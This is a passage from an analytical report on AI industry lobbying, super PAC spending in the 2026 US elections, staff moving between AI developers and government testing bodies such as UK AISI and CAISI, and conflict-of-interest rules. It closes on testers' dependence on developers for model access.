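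The table gives quarterly spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come mostly from Axios (2025) and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). OpenAI's first entry and Microsoft's second are estimates based on the growth rates The Next Web reported. A dash means the tallies left the company out.

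| Company | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | – | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Meta again spent the most on lobbying among the large technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a watchdog group. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' entries in the table add up to only $4.5 million. POGO may have added the income reported by outside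 lobbying firms, which a company's own total normally already includes. The 23% growth rate is probably more reliable than the $7.5 million total.

The table puts Google's lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2026 at $2.9 million. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) gives $4.13 million because it counts all of Google's parent company, Alphabet, including YouTube.

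Counts of lobbyists also need careful interpretation. Issue One found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. The number had risen to 324 by the second quarter, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). But 31 of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, and a lobbyist with many clients may spend only a few hours a month on each.

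### What a lobbying report leaves out

A company's quarterly lobbying report gives its total spending, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, the names of its lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The company doesn't have to break down the total by subject, name the officials its lobbyists met, or state which side it took.

The lack of a breakdown by subject is most significant for the biggest spenders. In one quarter of 2025, Meta lobbied on misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade and children's safety as well as AI, and Amazon's list included satellites, music licensing and taxes. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its $26.3 million went to lobbying on AI. Anthropic sells little besides AI, but much of the growth in its lobbying spending in early 2026 came from a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and the subjects it listed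 included procurement rules.

The missing positions matter more for the question of capture, because a federal form that names only the bills a company lobbied on does not show whether the company supported or opposed them. Anthropic has repeatedly lobbied for binding rules, and POGO's article notes that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI supported opposing bills on frontier AI in the spring of 2026, Munis reports.

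The widest estimate of AI lobbying comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, which found that Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 and nearly $300 million since the start of 2023. The 2025 total is partly inflated, because firms don't divide their fees by subject, so a contract that covers AI and taxes may count in full. The search terms also included "robotics", "big data" and "smart glasses". But the total leaves out everything that companies spent on in-house lobbyists. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz appears in Bloomberg's count with $1 million for all of 2025, while Axios found that it reported $1.3 million in the third quarter alone.

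Some of that $130 million came from organisations that don't develop AI. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million. Some spending on influence never appears in any register. Ian Kalin, who runs the defence company TurbineOne, told Bloomberg Government that his company pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for advice on AI messaging. Forbes Tate isn't registered as TurbineOne's lobbyist, so neither company has to disclose the fee.

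### Spending more because of trouble

Comparing what companies spent with how government treated them does not by itself show that the spending caused the treatment. Issue One lists Mark Zuckerberg's seat on a White House AI council among the benefits of the industry's political spending. The seat does give him access, but Meta was also the largest technology lobbyist under President Biden, who gave him no such post. The change of president therefore explains the appointment at least as well as the money does.

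Anthropic, by contrast, outspent OpenAI in the first half of 2026, yet in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced it to withdraw its newest models, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury that quarter. The government lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). The spending report does not show whether lobbyists talked officials out of a sensible precaution or engineers fixed what worried them.

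Companies in trouble hire more lobbyists, so high spending may coincide with bad treatment even where lobbying works. The sums are also tiny for these companies. Anthropic's record quarter of lobbying spending was about 0.01% of its revenue at the pace it had reached by August 2026. A developer could spend ten times as much on lobbying and barely notice, so the amount is a poor measure of how much a particular bill is worth to it.

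### Two networks with opposite aims

The election money came mainly from two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million in 2025. These reports do not name OpenAI itself as a donor.

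The Leading the Future network copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a large fund, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules for the industry, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI committees likewise set out to punish lawmakers who pushed state rules. Leading the Future has one arm for Republicans, American Mission, and one for Democrats, Think Big.

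Public First launched a few months later to counter it, and supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. Anthropic has given $40 million in two gifts to a connected nonprofit, Public First Action, according to the New York Post report *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

Anthropic barred Public First Action, a nonprofit, from spending Anthropic's donations on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) in The Intercept. This restricts Anthropic's money more than it restricts the group, because if Anthropic pays for staff, research and policy advertisements, the group can spend other people's donations on candidates. Public First Action did pass $3 million to a super PAC supporting one candidate, according to Earle, which is compatible with the condition if the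 money came from other donors. The condition keeps Anthropic at some distance from individual races, but its gifts can still indirectly affect them.

Only Leading the Future clearly matches the concern about corrosive capture. Public First could match the opposite concern, that a leading developer is funding a campaign for rules its rivals can't afford to follow. Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect this. The network's aims alone aren't enough to tell whether they are right, because it would seek much the same laws if its donors were simply worried about safety.

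Meta built a separate operation for state elections. In August and September 2025, it announced one committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes groups on both sides of the regulation debate trying to sway state races. States have written most of the binding American rules on AI, but committees of this kind can file their reports with state agencies, so totals for federal races may omit their spending.

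### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's donors are public, but many of the businesses it pays are not. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about the network's two arms, Think Big and American Mission (Campaign Legal Center, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Think Big had paid 96.8% of its money, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the advertising began (Campaign Legal Center, *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*). Both were registered in Delaware and gave mail centres as their addresses (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments,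 FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

By late October the payments had passed $30 million. The watchdog thinks the two companies passed the money on to established consultants and advertising firms that did not want their names in public filings. Their identities matter because super PACs are not allowed to coordinate their spending with candidates, and a consultant who works for both is one sign of coordination. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's reporting. The complaint doesn't allege that the network hid its donors, and nobody has ruled on it.

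### The New York primary

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, which is so strongly Democratic that the primary usually decides who goes to Congress.

Published totals for the race range from $2.4 million to more than $23 million because they cover different spending. The lowest, from the complaint by Campaign Legal Center (2026), covers only Leading the Future's attack advertisements up to early May. Stan reports that by the end of the race, Leading the Future's network had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. If the $8.1 million figure is right, about $13 million of that supported Bores. Earle gives $10 million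 for Anthropic-affiliated groups, a figure that may leave out allied committees with other donors.

By every final tally, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, but he came second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who also campaigned on AI safety. The more than $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores therefore helped elect another supporter of AI regulation. The spending also gave Bores publicity, and he told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

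This makes the race poor evidence that industry money can decide an election. The race could still deter state legislators from writing laws like Bores's, since they may remember that he lost and forget that Lasher won with similar views. Knowing whether Bores would have won without the attacks would require careful polling or a comparison with similar primaries.

### November 2026

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge, with about 42% of it going to the race in New York. They were far more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

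AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White and cited by Stan. Smaller groups outside the two networks spent some of this. Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million and ended with just over $20 million, so it must have spent at least $25 million on things other than these 68 races, unless the tallies cover different committees. Likely uses are staff, general advertising and state politics.

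The network spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race. By Stan's count, two of its committees spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts AI spending in the race at nearly $4.1 million. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

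The results White reported the morning after the election also include losses for the side that wants stronger rules. The table lists the races she described in which an AI group had spent at least $250,000.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's committees backed Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
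| Maine Senate | The same group spent $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First's network spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants tougher rules, later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First's network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans; another pro-regulation group spent $977,000 for his opponent in the primary | Evans lost |
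| Nebraska Senate | Public First spent $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Won |

Headlines about this election often combined AI and cryptocurrency spending, which gives a misleading picture of AI. White found that the two industries spent $250 million and put nearly three-quarters of it into competitive races, where most of it backed losers. But more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on one Senate race in Ohio, and the AI networks mostly avoided close contests in the autumn.

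A national swing also explains many of these losses. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most of the candidates in the table were Republicans. Anger about AI may have added to the swing, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance paid for that poll, though, and people who dislike such money may still vote for their usual party.

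In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The admission was notable because his own company's president had helped to fund the effort he was discussing. But his remark was about politics in general and came before the November elections, so it does not show what effect the spending had in Congress.

### What the money bought

Public evidence suggests that the election money achieved very little in the races it could have changed. Wins in safe seats are not good evidence of its influence either. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto and AI super PACs were undefeated only in races their candidates were always going to win. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which raises a committee's success rate and may earn some gratitude. Stand With Crypto used a version of it in 2024, when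 82% of the candidates it endorsed already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

When a legislator votes the way a donor wants, it is hard to tell whether the reason is gratitude or existing agreement. Public First Action spent roughly $100,000 on an advertisement praising Representative Nikki Budzinski of Illinois, who had written in a candidate survey that government oversight of AI was "essential". If she votes for a safety bill in 2027, the advertisement will probably not be the reason. Lobbyists and donors mostly support people who already agree with them, so simply comparing votes with donations will make almost any industry look powerful.

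A better test is to follow the same politicians over time and compare them with similar colleagues who got no help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the members Leading the Future supported had backed a national rulebook before the spending began, compared with 40% of similar members without support. If the shares later rise to 70% and 50%, both groups have moved ten points and the spending explains none of the gap. If they rise to 75% and 45%, the supported members have moved ten points further than the others, which might be due to the spending. New members have no earlier votes in Congress, so researchers would have to use their records in state legislatures or their answers to surveys like Budzinski's.

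Recorded votes on AI are rare, and some show almost no differences between legislators for researchers to explain. In 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Researchers can learn more from bill sponsorship, because members choose freely whether to add their names.

Sponsorship could also reveal deterrence, which election results can't show because a network with a large fund can frighten legislators without spending it. A loss in South Carolina doesn't prove that nobody was frightened. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress rests on fear, and that its defeat in Ohio has weakened it. The same may now be true of Leading the Future, but its remaining $20 million would still pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

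A network that wants to make an example of someone will choose a bill's lead author, as it did in New York. The lead author then bears nearly all the risk, whereas two campaigns against randomly chosen members of a group of 100 sponsors would expose each to a 2% risk. Deterrence would therefore show up mainly as bills that nobody was willing to introduce, and less as a shortage of co-sponsors. Researchers could look for legislators who drafted or promised an AI bill and then dropped it after June 2026.

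Researchers could also use the timing of primaries. The super PAC networks campaigned mostly in primaries, which American states hold on different dates between spring and autumn. If fear of attack matters, members should become more willing to sponsor AI bills after their own primary, relative to colleagues whose primary is still to come. Retiring members are a weaker comparison because they are free from both angry voters and super PACs, and since 2025 these two pressures have often pushed in opposite directions.

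Public anger may also matter less outside elections, on technical issues that get little public attention, where Culpepper found business strongest. Developers whose television advertisements failed may still do well in private negotiations over the details of a bill, and federal lobbying reports contain almost no detail about such negotiations.

### Reports that would help

Congress could fix the largest gap by requiring companies to state their position on each bill and estimate how much they spent on it. This is practical, since Iowa already requires lobbyists to declare whether they are for, against or undecided on individual bills. Canada's federal register goes further on contacts, requiring lobbyists to report each month the dates of certain meetings and which senior officials they met. With both kinds of data, a researcher could check whether an official changed position after meeting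 a developer, and whether the developer had asked for the change.

A company could declare support for a bill while proposing an amendment that removed the bill's main requirement, so the most useful rule would make lobbyists publish the wording they propose. This would also help protect honest expertise-sharing, because outsiders could see when a developer's edit had corrected a mistake. Companies might withhold some useful advice if every rough draft became public, but delaying publication by a few months would solve much of this problem. The law would also need to cover paid advisers such as those TurbineOne uses, or companies would shift their spending to them.

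Super PACs could report the businesses that ultimately receive their money, not only the company that passes it on. Earlier reporting deadlines would also help. Campaign Legal Center's *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* describes groups that form shortly before an election and time their spending so that voters don't learn who paid until afterwards. Nonprofits like Public First Action are a harder problem because they can often keep their donors' names private. The public knows about Anthropic's gifts to the group largely because Anthropic announced them. Requiring such nonprofits to name large donors would give researchers a fuller picture of both networks, though some donors to unpopular causes have good reasons to want privacy.

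Enforcement is the immediate weakness. The FEC needs four commissioners to open a formal investigation or impose a penalty, and by May 2026 it had lacked them for more than a year, according to NOTUS. It still lacked them in late October, so it could not act on the complaint about the Delaware companies while the election the complaint concerned went ahead.

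## Staff moving between developers and government

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying, but no register shows which officials came from an AI developer or left to join one. Journalists and campaigners have compiled most of what the public knows about these moves. The table lists prominent moves in both directions.

| Direction | Person | Earlier job | Later job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into government | Jade Leung | Leader of OpenAI's governance team | UK AISI from 2023, now chief technology officer |
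| Into government | Geoffrey Irving | Team leader at Google DeepMind, earlier at OpenAI | UK AISI from April 2024, later chief scientist |
| Into government | Paul Christiano | Leader of model alignment at OpenAI until 2021 | Head of AI safety at the US institute from 2024 |
| Into government | David Sacks | Partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, 2025 to early 2026 |
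| Into government | Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz | White House adviser on AI, 2025 to mid-2026 |
| Into government | Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI | Head of the White House science office from 2025 |
| Into government | Collin Burns | Researcher at Anthropic, earlier at OpenAI | Head of CAISI for four days in April 2026 |
| Out of government | Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | Anthropic from 2025 |
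| Out of government | Dean Ball | White House adviser on AI, April to August 2025 | OpenAI from July 2026 |
| Out of government | Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic's board from February 2026 |
| Out of government | Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic from October 2025 |
| Out of government | Matt Clifford | British prime minister's adviser on AI until mid-2025 | Anthropic from 2026 |

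Moves like these can affect policy through favours, outlook or skill. An official may treat a company leniently in the hope of a job there. Someone who has spent years at a developer may sincerely share its views, which Kwak calls cultural capture. A recruit may also have skills the government lacks. All three can apply to the same person, and it isn't possible to tell them apart from a career history alone.

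### Researchers who joined the testers

Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser, was the department's only AI researcher when Ian Hogarth took over the taskforce that became UK AISI. Within a year the taskforce had more than 30 technical researchers, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). It said it could not match industry pay but could "compete on mission", Computer Weekly reported. In another UK AISI report, Hogarth announced that Geoffrey Irving was joining and recalled that one potential recruit had doubted the taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

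Irving, the institute's best-known scientific recruit, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave for family reasons and start a nonprofit research organisation, so he did not go back to a developer. Rajkumar had left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The institute also recruits from outside the AI developers. Adam Beaumont, its interim director since September 2025, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

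Some evidence suggests that these recruits brought useful skill. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. Even if the institute's former OpenAI staff were protecting their old employer, they did not stop the institute from finding faults in OpenAI's model. But each company decided what to list, and a company loses little by admitting a fault it has already fixed. To rule out favours, a researcher would need to see the institute's full reports, including any faults the companies left out, and know who tested which model.

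Transformer found nothing from CAISI in the same documents, although Christiano had also come from OpenAI. The British institute had far more money and more than three times the staff, which probably explains more of the difference than anyone's previous job does.

### Officials who joined developers

Elizabeth Kelly ran the US institute when it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She later joined Anthropic to lead its work with nonprofits, schools and health organisations. Kelly served under President Biden and would probably have needed a new job in 2025 anyway, so the move alone does not show favouritism, although the timing looks bad. If she had favoured Anthropic, its agreement should have been softer than OpenAI's, or the institute should have tested its models less thoroughly. Checking this would require both agreements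 and both sets of test results.

In Britain, the best-known moves to developers have come from Downing Street. Sunak's government founded the institute, and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, now runs external affairs at Anthropic. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* suggests that access is the obvious thing for these companies to buy. Yet Sunak's party lost power in July 2024, and political contacts lose value once the politician leaves office, as former Senate aides in Washington found. Booth-Smith's contacts in other countries may be worth more to Anthropic than those in London.

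Clifford's move fits the access explanation better, because he had advised both Sunak and his Labour successor, Keir Starmer. He wrote Britain's AI action plan and joined Anthropic about a year after leaving his unpaid government post, according to AInauten's *Architect of British government's AI strategy joins Anthropic*, a summary of a Guardian report. According to a critical article in openDemocracy, British start-ups would now compete for contracts against someone with the phone number of every official who matters. Anyone who suspected a favour would need to compare drafts of the plan to see whether any changes helped Anthropic more than its rivals.

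Dean Ball, who proposed a market in private regulators, was the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025. A year later he became OpenAI's head of strategic futures, with a team working on public policy and the company's internal governance. According to a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, Ball has repeatedly supported preemption, one of OpenAI's main lobbying aims, and strongly opposed SB 1047. He opposed SB 1047 well before OpenAI hired him. OpenAI may therefore have hired someone who already agreed with it, much as lobbyists help politicians who already agree with them. Ball also told Axios that he took the job for the chance to shape a new kind of institution (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

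The job did not win OpenAI much goodwill either. In July 2026 Ball predicted that the administration would eventually make it legally risky for companies to use Chinese models. Sacks asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture, and a senior Pentagon official called him the AI world's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball replied that he had not meant the prediction as a recommendation.

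Anthropic had a similar disappointment. On 13 February 2026 it appointed Liddell, also a former senior executive at Microsoft, to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). Two weeks later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology.

Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) is the closest thing to a systematic count, and it found more than 100 former senior officials in the AI industry. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) puts 22 of them at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. Besides developers, the total covers chip makers, lobby groups, consultancies and investment firms. The researchers found people through targeted searches, not from a complete list of officials,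 so the count can't be used to calculate what share of Biden's staff went into AI or to compare it with the share who went to banks.

The count also covers only one administration and moves in one direction. It leaves out congressional staff such as Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus. According to Bloomberg Government, Samp heads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, which lobbied for OpenAI in 2026. The group behind the count keeps a separate list of people in and around the Trump administration, titled *AI Villains And The Trump Administration*. No published count appears to cover moves in both directions.

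### Investors in the White House

Sacks is the most disputed case. He was a special government employee, a status for people who serve no more than 130 days a year, which let him keep his job at Craft Ventures. American law makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, unless the government grants a waiver after deciding that the interest is too small to affect their work. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the first, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related holdings.

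In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, and reported that his policies could help many of them. His spokeswoman called the accusation of a conflict false and said government service had cost him money. The count isn't enough to show whether he had a conflict, because 449 tiny stakes could matter less than one large one, and the public does not know what he kept or when he sold the rest. A full list of his holdings, with values and sale dates, would be better evidence than either side has given.

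Sacks's interests also differed from those of the leading developers. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in July 2026 he called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition. It also reports that some Chinese models cost 18 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), against roughly $4 for comparable American ones. An investor with stakes in hundreds of start-ups gains if those companies can use the cheaper models. Sacks may sincerely believe, as many investors do, that open competition is good for the country, but if his investments did influence him, this would be capture by investors, at the expense of the two developers.

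The evidence on whether Sacks's presence changed policy is mixed. By June 2026 he had left for an advisory council and Krishnan was about to go. That month the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, a much heavier intervention than Sacks usually favoured. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described influence passing to the commerce and treasury secretaries. But the models had also become better at hacking, which would have worried any government. And Ryan Baasch, an official who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan, continued their push for preemption, so at least part of their agenda did not depend on them.

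Executives can advise a president without changing jobs, as they do on the council Sacks joined. Sacks and Kratsios chair the council. Its members include the heads of Meta and Nvidia (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). According to the Revolving Door Project, 12 of its first 13 members were technology executives or investors.

### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

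In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Majumdar and Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Trump bans AI firm Anthropic from federal agencies*). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for foreign adversaries. He also said that no organisation doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all, which exceeded his department's authority, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

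A California judge blocked the wider ban in March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation, The Daily Beast reported. The appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

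In the middle of this dispute, the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By this account, the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his paperwork. In a blunter account from the Washington Post, summarised by MeriTalk, the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic, and he was asked to resign. His LinkedIn page listed his Anthropic job, so either nobody had checked or the people who chose him hadn't thought it mattered.

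Burns had a conflict of interest. He had just left Anthropic, whose models he would be testing, and he may well have owned shares in it. The usual remedy is to sell the shares and stay out of the company's affairs for a year, but a CAISI director who couldn't deal with Anthropic would have missed much of the unit's most important work in 2026. A careful government might have rejected him for that reason alone.

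This explanation is less likely because the administration had given Sacks waivers and kept Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, as head of AI safety. Transformer attributes the removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is the new name of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker with personal and financial ties to Anthropic.) If that is right, politicians punished a link to one developer, which is almost the opposite of capture by that developer. The removal could still have suited Anthropic's rivals, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked for it. The vetting file would help identify the motive, because officials worried about a conflict of interest would have discussed recusal, while officials angry with Anthropic would have had no reason to.

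Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and had earlier run the Energy Department's science office. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios, but the department had not said so when it announced him in April. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head. Neither Fall nor Raman came from a developer, which avoided that kind of conflict, but the unit had had three leaders in about three months.

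In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to justify both departures by 1 September. His letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) refers to reports that the White House ousted both men, though most coverage describes Fall's departure as a resignation. A full answer could show whether a conflict of interest or a grudge was behind the departures.

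In October the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials to report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Kratsios used to work for Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to developers, so his decisions about testing deserve the same scrutiny as Burns's would have. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reported that Cairncross left in November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who was already coordinating AI policy, temporarily took over the cyber office, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

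### Waiting periods, recusal and shares

The American rules are stricter about what officials own, and the British ones are stricter about where they go next.

| Subject | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Former employer | Officials normally stay out of specific matters involving it, such as a contract, for one year | No fixed period; officials declare the interest and the department decides how to manage it |
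| Shares | Officials sell them, stay out of matters that affect them, or get a waiver | Officials declare them, and the department may require a sale |
| Next job | Officials may take it, but senior ones can't lobby their old agency for one year, and the highest-ranking face a two-year ban | Ministers and senior officials must seek approval or advice for two years after leaving; cabinet ministers normally wait at least three months |
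| Enforcement | Criminal penalties for the main rules on shares and lobbying | Mostly bad publicity; since October 2025, ministers who seriously break the rules may have to repay severance pay |

Both the American and British systems have gaps. The American limits on lobbying don't stop a former official from advising a company's lobbyists in private. An order by President Biden made his appointees promise to stay out of their former employers' affairs for two years, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In Britain, the committee that then advised on such jobs told Sunak not to lobby the government for Microsoft or Anthropic until two years after he left office. That condition ran out in July 2026, only nine months after he took the jobs. The British government can be firm about shares. Hogarth, also a technology investor, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies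 building foundation models when he became chair of the taskforce.

Stricter rules would make it harder for the testing bodies to recruit. A researcher who could earn a hypothetical $1 million a year at a developer would give up about $1.6 million by working for the US government for two years at $195,200, the top of the ordinary 2025 scale. A one-year ban on joining any developer afterwards would add about $800,000 to that loss if the researcher spent the year in a job that paid the same as government. Some people would still come, as Irving did, but probably fewer. The US government has also driven staff away without any such rule. In February 2025 it planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, the testing unit's parent agency, according to Lawfare.

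The effect of a ban would depend on what developers hire former testers to do, as the contrast between tough SEC lawyers and lenient patent examiners suggests. A developer that wants to find faults in its own models has reason to hire the toughest testers, but one that wants its next model to get through government testing quickly may prefer more accommodating ones. The risk is therefore probably greater among directors and policy advisers, who decide what to test and what to tell ministers, than among the engineers who run the tests.

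A sensible rule would treat engineers and directors differently. An engineer who used to work for OpenAI can easily swap OpenAI tests with a colleague for a year, and could then leave for any developer without a long wait. A director can't hand over so much of the job, so it seems fair to ask directors to sell their shares before they start and accept a waiting period when they leave. The government could pay them during that wait. A year's pay at the top of the 2025 scale would be about 2% of the American unit's regular $10 million allocation.

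Either rule would work better if the testing body kept records of who had worked for which developer, who took part in each test, what they found and who changed the final report. A body that tests a few dozen models a year will never make enough decisions to reveal favouritism statistically, as researchers did with patent examiners, but an auditor could still read the file on a single test and ask why a serious finding had disappeared from the final draft.

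## Testing bodies that depend on developers for access and knowledge

Even a testing body with no ties to any developer relies on developers for access. A developer that dislikes a result can provide less access next time, which gives the testing body a reason to be lenient. In 2026, however, the most visible interference with the American unit came from the White House, and the part developers played in it is much harder to establish.

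### What testers need from a developer

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The version customers will use probably refuses to answer, and the tester can't tell from a refusal how much dangerous information the model contains or what a criminal could extract with a clever enough trick. So the tester asks the developer for a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which customers can't buy. Developers have often supplied such versions to the American government, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

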